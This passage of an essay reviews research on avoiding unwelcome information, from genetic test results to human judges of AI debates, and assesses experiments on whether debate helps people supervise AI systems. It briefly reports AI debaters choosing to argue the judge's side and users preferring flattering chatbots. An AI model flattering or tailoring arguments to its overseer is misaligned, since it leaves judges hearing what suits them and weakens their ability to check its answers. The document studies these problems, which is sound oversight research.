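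None of these findings shows how the same people would have felt without a result. The REVEAL trial of Alzheimer's risk comes closer. In *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (2009), Robert Green, Scott Roberts and colleagues randomly assigned 162 healthy adults who had a parent with the disease either to learn their *APOE* type or not. Over the next year, average anxiety, depression and distress about the test were nearly the same in both groups. Even people who learned they carried the ε4 variant did not differ significantly from those who were not told their type, though they were more distressed about the test than those who learned they did not carry it.

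People seem to stay calm even when the result is more definite. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer's Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* cites a review in which distress about the test was similarly low whether a bad result meant a higher risk or near-certain disease. Most of the evidence in that review came from REVEAL, whose volunteers were largely female and well educated. *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information* reports that the second and third REVEAL trials also excluded people with severe anxiety or depression, who might have had the most to fear.

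A few people may take the news badly even if the average person does not. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers* summarizes a study by Romero and colleagues in which 8 of 27 people with ε4 felt depressed a month after learning it, and 4 still did after ten months. None of the people without ε4 felt depressed at either time. Learning one's *APOE* type also had adverse effects on how people judged their memory and how well they did on memory tests.

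### Whether these findings apply to people who decline

The people in these studies had chosen to find out, or had at least volunteered for research in which they might. This selection can be strong. In *CONNECT4 APOE*, a newer trial that compared telephone and video calls as ways of giving *APOE* results, 598 of 604 participants chose to learn their type. Such a trial can help a clinic decide how to deliver results, but it includes almost nobody who would rather not know theirs.

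*Characterization of a Large Group of Individuals with Huntington Disease* allows a rough comparison of relatives who had taken the test with those who had not, because the researchers knew the gene status of both. On a scale of behavioral problems from 0 to 44, carriers averaged 6.9 if they had taken the test and 6.4 if they had not. Noncarriers averaged 4.9 and 4.5, respectively. Taking the test seems to have made little difference. But the study included 248 tested carriers and only 41 tested noncarriers, although the test gives good news at least as often as bad. People who had received good news apparently had less reason to join, so the tested groups are not typical.

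CancerNetwork reported on a talk by the psychologist Caryn Lerman about 282 people, 90 of whom had declined a *BRCA1* test for breast cancer risk. Over six months, depression did not change significantly among carriers, noncarriers or those who declined. However, among 327 members of families with *BRCA1* or *BRCA2* variants, symptoms of depression became more common in people who declined their results and were already very stressed about cancer. The share with symptoms rose from 26% to 47% within a month, while it stayed the same among equally stressed carriers who had learned their result. Declining may not have caused the increase. *Psychological outcomes and risk perception after genetic testing and counselling* points out that women who refuse their results may already be likely to do badly, whether or not they learn them.

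Living without a result can be tiring. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease*, interviewed 12 untested people in the UK. One of them, Lisa, had a habit of rubbing her feet together in bed, and would try to stop in order to check that the movement was voluntary. Others recited names or did puzzles to reassure themselves that the disease had not started. But Cooper and colleagues recruited them through a charity and an online group for Huntington's disease, which people who seldom think about the disease are unlikely to use. They also cite a study that found no significant difference in well-being between people at risk and people who had pursued testing.

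The argument that people overestimate their distress has a further gap, because researchers can test it only by comparing how people expect to feel with how they later feel. People who take the test presumably expect to cope, and most do, so their forecasts may be fairly accurate. A woman who expects not to cope may also be right, especially if she has recently been severely depressed, but nobody can check her forecast without giving her the result. A randomized reward, like the vouchers in Malawi, could bring in some people who would otherwise have stayed away, and their feelings afterwards would be much better evidence. That evidence would still not cover people whom no reward would persuade.

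Offer and colleagues planned a third meta-analysis, on how avoidance affects well-being, life satisfaction and mortality, but found too little data to complete it. Their institute's public summary nevertheless calls avoidance "not irrational", on the grounds that emotions and thought processes drive it, though these can also lead to mistakes. The evidence shows that most people who choose to take a predictive test cope with the result for at least the first year or so. This is encouraging for people who are undecided, but it doesn't mean that those who have firmly decided against the test are wrong.

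### The right not to know

The argument for leaving such people alone does not require their choice to be wise:

1. A competent adult is entitled to decide matters that mainly concern her own life.
2. Whether to learn her genetic status is such a matter, because the knowledge may change how she sees herself and she cannot get rid of it.
3. So other people should not force the knowledge on her, unless her ignorance seriously endangers someone else.

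It matters to many people at risk that they could not unlearn the result. HealthDay (2019) reports that 66% of the PHAROS participants gave this as a major reason for not taking the test.

International law gives some recognition to a right not to know. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention (1997), a treaty on human rights and medicine, entitles people to know any health information collected about them, but also requires others to respect a wish not to know. It allows national laws to make exceptions in the patient's interests. UNESCO's Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights (1997) calls for respect for each person's right to decide whether to learn their genetic results. The convention binds only countries that have ratified it, which the UK has not, and the declaration is not binding.

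Philosophers disagree about what the right not to know protects. Tuija Takala, in *The Right to Genetic Ignorance Confirmed* (1999), and Roberto Andorno, in *The Right Not to Know* (2004), base it on autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own life. If autonomy entitles her to ask for information, it also entitles her to refuse it. Andorno adds that she must explicitly choose not to know, and that a risk of serious harm to others can override the right.

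Requiring an explicit choice causes trouble when a doctor finds something by accident, because asking a patient whether she wants to know about a gene for dementia largely reveals that she has it. The legal scholar Graeme Laurie instead treats the right not to know as a matter of privacy. In his view, telling someone unwanted facts about herself is an intrusion even if she never thought to refuse them. This protects the patient better, but the doctor must guess what she would want.

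### Whether choosing ignorance undermines autonomy

Rosamond Rhodes argues in *Genetic Links, Family Ties, and Social Bonds* (1998) that autonomy counts against declining to know. On her Kantian view, people have a duty to govern their own lives, and those who refuse facts that bear on their decisions leave their lives to chance instead. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood similarly argue in *Ignorance, Information and Autonomy* (2001) that a person who doesn't know how long she is likely to live cannot plan the rest of her life rationally. They accept that she may be at liberty to turn information away, but argue that doing so reduces her control over her life and so cannot be defended as an exercise of autonomy.

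One answer is that nobody can plan with all the relevant facts, so an autonomous person has to decide which ones to pursue. The 25-year-old knows her risk (50%), what the disease does and what the test would tell her. She can decline the test and still save some money in case she falls ill. Andorno also argues that refusing can enhance autonomy, which is plausible for someone who would be too depressed after a bad result to plan anything.

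This answer works for people who keep their real odds in mind. It is less convincing for the PHAROS participants who had clear signs of the disease but said they could not have the gene. If they believed what they said, they were basing their plans on a false belief. Rhodes's objection applies to them, at least if they had ignored their symptoms rather than failed to notice them.

Harris and Keywood also claim, more modestly, that a wish not to know does not automatically take priority over other people's interests. Andorno already accepts part of this by making an exception for serious harm.

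### An untested parent and an adult child

Suppose a woman of 50 has a 50% risk of Huntington's disease and has decided never to take the test. Her 24-year-old son has a 25% risk and wants to know before he has children. The figures below are not adjusted for the mother's age, which would lower both risks a little.

| Son's result | Chance of this result | Mother's risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
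| He carries the gene | 25% | Nearly 100% |
| He does not carry the gene | 75% | 33% |

Out of 100 such pairs, 50 mothers carry the gene, and 25 of them have passed it on to their sons. The other 75 sons get good news, but 25 of them have a mother who carries the gene. A son's good news is therefore only partly reassuring for his mother, whose chance of carrying the gene falls from one in two to one in three.

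The son could promise not to tell her his result, but he would have to keep quiet about good news as well as bad. If he would tell her that he was free of the gene, she could infer from his silence that he had it. He may also find it hard to hide a bad result for decades, or to explain why he and his partner are having embryos screened. Ballard and colleagues note that testing can strain a family when relatives oppose it, have not been tested themselves or deny their own risk.

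International guidelines for Huntington's testing, published in 1994, asked counselors to take extreme care when an adult child's test could reveal the status of a parent who does not want to know, and to try to reach a solution with the family. Most of the patient organizations involved thought the child's right to know should come first if this failed. This seems correct. A mother's right not to know protects her from having the answer forced on her. If it also let her veto her son's test, she would be deciding what he may learn about his own body. He owes her discretion, and the clinic should discuss with him how he will keep the result from her before it takes his blood.

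An outsider may not know what a parent is protecting by declining a genetic result. CancerNetwork describes a man who did not want his *BRCA1* result, although his three daughters, all in their thirties, wanted theirs. None of them carried the variant. If his own risk was originally 50%, their results would have lowered it to about 11%. Six months later, his doctor learned that his reluctance was about his parentage rather than cancer. He had believed all his life that his uncle was his biological father, and he had correctly guessed that the test could show this.

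### Non-directive counseling

Genetic counselors try to respect choices like these by not recommending for or against a predictive test. This approach, called non-directive counseling, comes from the psychologist Carl Rogers. The patient defines the problem and the goals, and the counselor helps her work towards them. A directive counselor, as Doheny and colleagues explain, instead defines the problem, identifies its causes and suggests solutions. The non-directive approach suits Huntington's testing because the patient has to live with the result and no medical consideration settles whether she should take the test.

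A non-directive counselor can still ask hard questions. Kate, who was under 18 when she came to the clinic, said a positive result would give her more reason to live her life while she could. Her counselor asked whether she couldn't do that anyway. Kate replied that she just wanted to know.

Doheny and colleagues studied 21 consultations with 15 patients in England and Wales and argue that this questioning is less neutral than it looks. Patients cannot get the test without the clinic, which decides how many appointments they need and whether their reasons are good enough. Counselors also tended to focus on the patient's feelings and neglect money and family. John said one appointment had cost him £60 when his household was counting every penny, but the conversation moved to why he expected a positive result. Rebecca, a mother of two young children, said she wanted to get the test "over and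 done with", but her counselor recommended another session. Doheny and colleagues suggest that her family, which had several health problems, may have needed to know whether it could rely on her in the future.

That reading of Rebecca's case is speculative, and her counselor had a good reason for caution, since a patient has to keep living with a positive result. The complaint about cost and repeated visits is stronger, especially as many patients have decided before they arrive. In *Experiences of predictive genetic testing in inherited motor neuron disease*, people seemed to value genetic counselors more for information and support than for help with the decision. Doheny and colleagues also want counselors to show patients what a convincing case for testing would look like. This would be fairer to people who express themselves badly, but counselors will learn less from patients' answers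 if they have already told them the right ones.

The process also requires only people who want the test to explain their choice, which they do over several appointments. Someone who doesn't want it can stay at home without anyone challenging her assumptions, and she may not know, for instance, that embryo screening is possible. Clinics could offer her a conversation without expecting her to take the test. To remain non-directive, they could not use some of the exercises psychologists use to reduce avoidance, such as asking people only what they might lose by not knowing.

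### Private choices and duties to weigh evidence

The right not to know is strongest when the information is about the person who refuses it and that person bears most of the consequences. A doctor who leaves a patient's scan unopened because she dreads what it will show meets neither condition, and the patient is relying on her to read it. The same is true of a juror who stops listening to upsetting testimony, or an assessor who decides a disability claim without reading the medical report. Each has accepted a task that consists largely of weighing evidence, and other people will act on the decision assuming that the evidence was weighed.

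The feelings of jurors and doctors still count. A juror who cannot bear to look at the photographs in a murder trial can ask the judge to excuse her, and a doctor can pass a distressing case to a colleague, so that someone else can examine the evidence. But a juror who stays on the jury is not entitled to ignore half the case and then vote.

Some roles require people not to know certain things. In the Max Planck Society's *Deliberate ignorance can be understood as a cultural skill*, the legal scholar Christoph Engel gives the example of American trials, where jurors generally may not hear about a defendant's criminal past as evidence of guilt. Orchestras hold auditions behind a curtain so that a player's sex and appearance cannot influence the committee. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Deliberate ignorance* cites medical trials in which neither patients nor doctors know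 who is receiving the real treatment.

These rules restrict information to make the decision more accurate or fair. Someone sets them in advance, and they apply whichever conclusion the missing information would support. A juror who stops listening because she dislikes the conclusion the testimony supports has made an exception for herself, and the other jurors may not know about it.

A person's role can also limit her right not to know about her own health. A surgeon at risk of Huntington's disease may decline the gene test, because a positive result would not show that her hands are unsteady now. But if her colleagues notice unusual movements, she cannot keep operating unless she is examined.

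## The argument that human judges may turn away from threatening AI arguments

A juror who stops listening still gets to vote, and the same is true of a person who judges an AI debate without reading all of it. Most research on avoidance concerns private choices about test results, but it suggests a worry about judges:

1. People often avoid threatening information when they can.
2. An AI system's argument can threaten its judge, for instance by implying that her habits are harming her, that her job is obsolete, that her political group is wrong or that she has behaved badly.
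3. A judge has ways out. She can skim the argument, make up her mind before she reaches it, or withdraw.
4. A judge who takes one of these ways out does not weigh the argument.

So verdicts on threatening questions may follow judges' comfort instead of the truth.

The third premise is easy to accept, since few procedures can force a person to read carefully. The fourth is true of skipping and partly true of skimming, but withdrawal is different because a judge who withdraws gives no verdict. If 20 of the 50 smokers on a panel of 100 leave a debate about smoking, the remaining 80 may well decide it more accurately than the full panel would have. The first two premises are the most doubtful. People who avoid test results may not avoid arguments, and an argument may not threaten anyone the way a test result does.

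### Whether people avoid opposing arguments

The best-known evidence that people will give up money to avoid an argument comes from Frimer, Skitka and Motyl (2017), in *Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure*. They asked 202 Americans whether same-sex marriage should be legal, then entered them in a drawing for $10. Participants could keep the $10 prize by reading eight statements against their own view and answering a question about each, or accept a $7 prize and read eight statements on their own side instead. Of these participants, 63% chose the smaller prize, as did 62% of the 245 people in a repeat of the study. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage chose it about equally often.

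Giving up $3 of the prize was a small sacrifice, because if one person in 202 won, it cost each participant about a cent and a half on average, though nobody told them their odds. Frimer and colleagues also note that they had no control condition with statements on a neutral subject, so it is unclear how many people would have taken the smaller prize for some other reason.

People can prefer hearing from their own side without avoiding the other. In a later study, Frimer and colleagues asked Canadians how interested they were in hearing why people supported each party, and used undecided voters as a baseline. Supporters of the left-wing New Democrats were less interested than undecided voters in hearing from Conservatives, which looks like avoidance. Conservatives were more interested than undecided voters in hearing from other Conservatives, but no less interested in hearing from New Democrats.

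Researchers have studied this preference, called selective exposure, since the 1950s. In a typical experiment, people state an opinion and then choose from a list of articles, half of which support it. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 300 such comparisons and found that people preferred agreeable material by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* converts this to about 1.9 supporting items for every opposing one, which would mean that about a third of what people choose to read contradicts them.

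The preference varies a good deal with the circumstances. In the table, a negative number means that people preferred opposing material.

| Circumstances | Average preference for agreeable material | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tied to the person's values | 0.51 | 120 |
| Issue not tied to the person's values | 0.24 | 180 |
| Opposing material of high quality | 0.40 | 173 |
| Opposing material of low quality | 0.01 | 23 |
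| Agreeable material more useful for a task | 0.54 | 17 |
| Both kinds equally useful | 0.38 | 272 |
| Opposing material more useful for a task | −0.39 | 11 |

The last row is less reassuring about judges than it seems. A judge does need the opposing argument for her task, but in nine of that row's 11 comparisons, people were preparing to debate an opponent or to argue against their own view, so they needed the other side's material more than their own. A judge needs both equally, and people in the row for equally useful material still preferred the agreeable kind, although most of them had no task at all and so are an imperfect match too. The figures for quality are even less reassuring. People did not mind weak opposing material, perhaps because they expected to refute it easily, but AI debaters are supposed to produce strong arguments.

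The preference for agreeable material was about as large when the issue could affect people's own lives as when it could not. In the experiments closest to a judge's situation, people chose material on someone else's behalf, and the results conflict. In two experiments that Hart and colleagues include, people deciding for themselves preferred agreeable material, but advisers showed almost no preference. In another, advisers whose decision was binding showed one of the largest preferences in the collection (2.76).

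Judges may be less prone to this avoidance in a debate, because a debate has only two sides. Fischer and colleagues found that people offered ten articles usually preferred those that agreed with them, but when there were only two, people more often preferred the one that contradicted them. A judge who reads only one side of a debate will also almost certainly notice having skipped the other.

### What people do after they start reading

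A judge who turns away from an argument might act more like a reader who abandons an article halfway than one who chooses articles from a list. Garrett (2009), in *Echo chambers online?*, recorded both behaviors among 727 readers of two partisan American news sites, one on the left and one on the right. Each reader saw headlines and short excerpts of five news stories on a political issue they cared about, ticked the ones they wanted to read, and then had 15 minutes to read them.

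Readers were clearly more likely to pick a story they expected to support their views, but only slightly less likely to pick one they expected to challenge them, and the latter effect was marginally significant. Once they opened a story, they spent longer on it the more it challenged their views. Garrett's estimates imply that, other things being equal, readers would spend about twice as long on a story with the most opposing content as on one with the least.

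This is strong evidence against the first premise as it applies to arguments, since these were committed partisans who could close the window whenever they liked. But half of the volunteers never finished the study, and those who did had chosen the stories they read. Long reading times also don't show that people read fairly. Garrett had predicted the result partly because people spend time looking for flaws in what they disagree with, and a judge who reads that way is discounting the argument.

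People may also expect opposing arguments to feel worse than they do. Across five studies with 2,455 people, Dorison, Minson and Rogers (2019), in *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts*, found that partisans overestimated how bad opposing views would make them feel. Clinton voters, for example, expected to be more upset by President Trump's inaugural address than they were when they watched it. Partisans made this mistake because they underestimated how much of the other side's case they would agree with. Correcting their expectations reduced selective exposure by 24 to 34%. Judges who have sat through a few debates may correct their expectations too, so any avoidance should be strongest among beginners.

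### Choosing an AI system and staying with it

Many people prefer an AI system that agrees with them. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering system, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The flattering system was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Those who chose the challenging system were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice, which is what a judge should look for.

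*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports that when people chose between two fact-checking chatbots, one designed to lean left and one to lean right, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Among moderates, 75.4% also chose the left-leaning chatbot. With moderates as a rough baseline, politics explains little of the liberals' choice and much more of the conservatives'.

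A judge usually cannot choose her debaters, so it matters more whether people leave a conversation with an AI system that disagrees with them. Paid participants seldom do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that between 3.5 and 5.0% of people failed to give a final opinion after a conversation meant to persuade them. In two of its four studies, this rate differed between groups and was lower among people who talked to an AI system.

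Two studies of conversations about conspiracy theories give more cause for concern. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts* (2026), 3.7% of people in the group that had a full conversation with an AI system dropped out, compared with about 1% in the other two groups, excluding people for whom the system failed to load. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found a much larger gap among 766 people. In that study, 32 people dropped out of the group in which an AI system argued against a conspiracy theory, compared with 3 in the group in which it discussed something irrelevant and none in the group given a list of information. If the three groups were about the same size, roughly one in eight people in the first group dropped out.

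So few people left the irrelevant conversation that the effort of chatting is unlikely to explain the difference. Those who left had not believed in the conspiracy noticeably more than those who stayed, which counts against the obvious explanation that they felt threatened, since firm believers would then have left most often. People may instead have disliked being personally contradicted, message after message. A judge who reads a debate between two AI systems avoids this, because the systems contradict each other. The risk seems greater in consultancy, where she faces a single system.

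Dropout rates also miss participants who disengage without quitting. A participant who wants her payment will click through to the end, and she counts as having finished even if she skimmed every message.

### How an argument differs from a gene test

The second premise is that an argument is a threat comparable to a bad test result. The two differ in several ways, most of which make people less likely to avoid the argument.

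A patient can hardly dispute the repeat count from a genetic test, but a judge can read a threatening argument and dismiss it, which is easier than avoiding it. If an AI system argues that her profession is obsolete, she can decide that the argument's figures are doubtful or that the system is biased. She may be right, because at least one of the two arguments in a debate is for a wrong answer.

A test result is also permanent, whereas a judge who finds an argument convincing can later hear a rebuttal. A patient doesn't know the result until he reads it, but the judge knows both answers before the debate starts, including the one she dislikes. If she skips the argument for that answer, she misses only the reasons for it, though she could still dread finding those reasons good.

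Finally, judges are paid and have accepted a duty to weigh the evidence, whereas patients don't have to explain to anyone why they avoid medical information. Payment probably does more to stop judges from leaving than to make them read carefully, since an employer can see that a judge has left but can't see when one is skimming.

AI systems may sometimes spare judges a threatening argument by taking the judge's side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) described to four AI models a judge whose views conflicted with the models' usual answers, then let the models choose which side of a moral or political question to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side. In a debate, the judge still hears the unwelcome argument because a second system has to make it. In consultancy, where only one system argues, she might hear only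 what suits her, without having avoided or discounted anything. But the actual judge in the experiment was an AI model told to be objective, so the results show which side debaters choose, not how people read arguments that threaten them.

### Whether discounting takes the place of avoidance

If a judge can protect herself as well by discounting an argument as by skipping it, she has little reason to skip it. In his third study, Meese tested whether people substitute one defense for the other. He had 238 people complete an invented test of their risk of spreading COVID-19, then let half of them decline the result and gave it to the other half without asking. Everyone who received a result was told that their risk was fairly high. If avoidance and discounting are substitutes, the group with no choice should be more critical than those who chose to see their result, because it still contains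 the people who would have declined.

The group with no choice did disparage the result more, scoring 2.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.46 in the other group. But only seven people in the other group had declined, and for their absence to explain the whole gap, they would have needed to average about 7.5, which is above the scale's maximum. Something else must account for at least half of the difference, and Meese suggests that people may resent having no choice. There is better evidence that people who would decline are more critical in the responses of 12 people in the group with no choice, who said afterwards that they would have declined and who disparaged the result more than the others did.

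His fourth study shows that the two defenses can also vary together. Students ordered a meal from a mock restaurant menu and could then learn how many calories it contained. Those who had just written about feeling uncertain declined the calorie count less often than a control group (22.6% compared with 37.8%), and those of them who saw it were more inclined to believe it. This suggests that avoidance and disbelief have a common cause, which a procedure might reduce, but it doesn't show that blocking one produces the other.

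In AI debate, substitution would make judges skip threatening arguments less often than the research on test results suggests. It would also make skipping matter less, because if a rule forced judges to open every argument, some who would have avoided an argument would discount it instead, and their verdicts would change little. The conclusion of the four-premise argument could then be true even if its first premise were false when applied to arguments, because judges would read the threatening argument but give it too little weight, and so still favor the more comfortable verdict.

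### Overload and distrust as rival explanations

Judges may also disengage because of overload or distrust, which predict medical avoidance better than perceived threat does. Debates are long and often technical, and some judges will distrust anything an AI system writes.

Arguing with an AI system is tiring. People who did so for a median of 16 minutes in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) rated the mental effort at 7.0 out of 9, though the comparison groups rated their writing tasks nearly as demanding, at 6.4. If fatigue makes a judge skim, it should affect their reading of both sides. But time pressure can also strengthen a preference for agreeable material. In an experiment by Smith and colleagues that Hart and colleagues include, it raised that preference from 0.26 to 0.99 among people who were about to explain their opinion. In another, by Fischer and colleagues, a mental distraction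 instead removed a very large preference. Overload may therefore be a separate cause of disengagement in some settings and worsen the effect of threat in others.

People who distrust an AI seem more likely to discount its arguments than to leave the conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warning people about AI persuasion reduced its effect by about 46%. In the paper's first study, people who had been warned were no more likely to drop out. In the second, 11.6% dropped out after the most specific warning and 7.9% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade the reader. The notice made the chatbot less persuasive, but only 15 of the 1,025 people who reached the notice quit before the conversation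 began. In the conspiracy study, people who quit trusted AI, if anything, slightly more than those who stayed.

Judges may also skip arguments because they are sure they already know better. Minson and Dorison compare three explanations of why people dislike opposing views: the views threaten their self-image, the views take effort to process, or people believe they see the world objectively and that anyone who disagrees must be ignorant or biased. They find the strongest evidence for the last, known as naive realism. Such a judge is bored or irritated by the argument, not afraid of it. Reassuring her would achieve little, but asking her to state the other side's best point might help.

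### A judge who smokes

Suppose that a woman who smokes five cigarettes a day judges a debate on whether smoking so little still carries a serious risk of heart disease. One AI system argues that it does, which threatens her, and the other argues that the risk is minor. She starts out undecided, at even odds. Suppose also that a careful reader would find the threatening argument strong enough to multiply the odds of a serious risk by 6, and the comforting one strong enough to divide them by 2. (All of these numbers are invented.)

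| What the judge does | Threatening argument | Comforting argument | Her probability that the risk is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both fully | × 6 | ÷ 2 | 75% |
| Skips the threatening one | No effect | ÷ 2 | 33% |
| Reads but discounts the threatening one | × 1.5 | ÷ 2 | 43% |
| Skims both, so that each has a weaker effect | × 2.4 | ÷ 1.4 | 63% |
| Distrusts both and ignores them | No effect | No effect | 50% |

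Of these responses, only skipping the threatening argument or discounting it leads the judge to the wrong verdict. Skimming both sides makes her less sure of the right verdict, and distrusting both does not change her view. Her verdict alone would not show whether she had skipped the argument or discounted it.

Research on smokers gives some idea of how a judge might respond to a threatening argument. In Brock and Balloun's four experiments with speeches obscured by static, smokers' preference for the agreeable speech ranged from 0.74 to 1.21, and nonsmokers' from −0.06 to 0.42, according to Hart and colleagues. But a 1963 study by Feather found almost no preference among smokers (0.06), and one by Canon and Matthews found it among smokers who were concerned about their health (0.89) but not among the rest (−0.06). A smoker who already worries about her heart is therefore more likely to avoid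 threatening information than one who never thinks about it.

She would probably be a discounter too. When Meese assigned 1,144 adults to risk tests for nine diseases, people disparaged the lung cancer result more than any other. About 21% of those who took the lung cancer test declined to receive their result, compared with 15% across all the tests, though the differences between diseases were not significant overall. Not all of his participants smoked, and many may have doubted the result because a short questionnaire predicts a person's risk poorly.

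A researcher could test which explanation is right by giving the same debate to smokers and nonsmokers, varying which argument comes first, and recording how long each person spends on each argument. A short quiz on both arguments would identify judges who left the page open without reading it. If smokers spent less time on the threatening argument and remembered less of it than nonsmokers did, they would be avoiding it. If they remembered it equally well but were less convinced, they would probably be discounting it. If both groups lost interest at the same paragraph, the paragraph itself would probably be the cause.

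## What debate experiments with human judges show about disengagement

In two experiments, people judged AI debates on questions about which they already held a belief. Neither experiment was designed to study disengagement, but both recorded each judge's answer before and after the arguments, so they show how often people who started out wrong changed their minds.

### COVID-19 claims and judges with opposing beliefs

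Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 as a topic because people hold strong and conflicting beliefs about it. They recruited 68 American judges through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the rest were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

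At the start of each session, a judge read a claim that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim, for example, was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The judge said whether she thought the claim was true and how confident she was. In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, one copy argued for a single answer, which was right about half the time. The judge had to write at least 50 characters in response to each round, and then gave a final answer. A session took about 11 minutes.

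The table shows the share of correct answers before and after 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debates improved the accuracy of both skeptical and mainstream judges by about 7 percentage points, so skeptics did not shut out the arguments any more than mainstream judges did. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. For skeptics, the difference was only 4.7 points and could be due to chance.

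The design of the comparison somewhat favors debate. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practiced, and probably more careful, than the consultancy judges. However, the debate and consultancy sessions started from similar accuracy.

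### When the consultant contradicted the judge

In consultancy, a judge sometimes faced a single AI system that argued against her first answer. If people disengage from unwelcome arguments, they should do so here. Accuracy in these sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7% overall. It fell from 65.5% to 52.6% among mainstream judges but rose from 59.8% to 65.4% among skeptics. The detailed figures suggest that judges gave in more often than they resisted, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often made judges resist.

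| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judge's final answer matched the consultant's |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the judge and was right | 83 | 75% |
| Contradicted the judge and was wrong | 140 | 51% |
| Agreed with the judge and was right | 135 | 90% |
| Agreed with the judge and was wrong | 90 | 81% |

Overall, judges adopted the consultant's answer in about 60% of the sessions in which it contradicted them. Accuracy fell because most judges were right at the start, so a consultant that contradicted them was usually wrong. Skeptics were harder to sway than mainstream judges, mainly when the consultant was wrong. In those sessions, skeptics gave up a correct answer 39% of the time, compared with 60% for mainstream judges. Some distrust of a lone AI system seems to have helped the skeptics.

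A judge who ignored the consultant would presumably have kept her first answer. When the consultant was right, judges kept a wrong answer in only 21 of 83 sessions, and in some of those they may have read the argument and found it weak. Disengagement was therefore uncommon in these sessions, or at least seldom prevented a judge from reaching the right answer.

### Debates about little-known technologies

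For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten topics on which people have weaker beliefs, including supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and exascale computers. Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, for instance that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (which is true) or that it funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable.

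In the main debate condition, participants read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 about the specific statements and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so debates were no longer than about 600 words. In the consultancy condition, participants could question a single system. Other participants answered a question on a related subject after the debate, or discussed the debate in a group. The analysis covered 507 human judgments, but the main comparison used only 172 of them.

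| Judges | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, correct general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, mistaken general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Consultancy, correct general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, mistaken general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

The improvement after debates was statistically significant. Nineteen judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. If switches in either direction had been equally likely, about half of these 23 judges would have switched to the right answer. Judges with a mistaken general belief improved the most, though they also had the most room to improve.

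The result is still modest. With 92 judges, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the 9-point lead over consultancy could be due to chance.

Consultancy failed even though its judges evidently took in what the consultant wrote. About 43% of them changed their answers, 16 for the better and 18 for the worse, and average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, but they could not tell whether the consultant was right.

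### What the designs can and cannot detect

Both experiments drew people who were willing to read, since participants had signed up to read and answer questions for pay. Neither experiment offered them a way to skip an argument and still finish. The argument that judges may turn away assumes that they have ways to avoid what they are shown, and here the main ways were to skim or to quit.

Rahman and colleagues removed many of the participants who seemed to have disengaged. They surveyed 650 people, shortlisted 158 and kept 68. They probably excluded many of the 650 for having beliefs that fit neither group, but the later cuts also took account of how thorough people's answers were and how long they had taken. After the sessions, the researchers discarded incomplete and abnormally fast responses. They report how many valid sessions remained but not how many they discarded.

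Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They excluded participants who finished very quickly or failed an attention check, which asked about an uncontroversial point in the material. They also removed some people at random to balance the numbers with correct and mistaken general beliefs, so the 27% excluded were not all inattentive. The attention check would catch someone who had read nothing, but probably not someone who had read only the side she liked, because either side might mention an uncontroversial point.

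These exclusions are sensible when studying whether debates help people who read them, but they are a problem when testing whether debate works for supervising AI systems, because a judge not reading the debate is one way the procedure can fail.

Neither paper reports how long judges spent on each argument. Session times and attention checks cannot distinguish a judge who read both sides evenly from one who studied the side she agreed with and skimmed the other. Rahman and colleagues also collected the replies that judges wrote after each round, which are more useful. They have released their data, so a researcher could check whether judges responded to both debaters or mainly to the one they agreed with. This would cost little and require no new participants.

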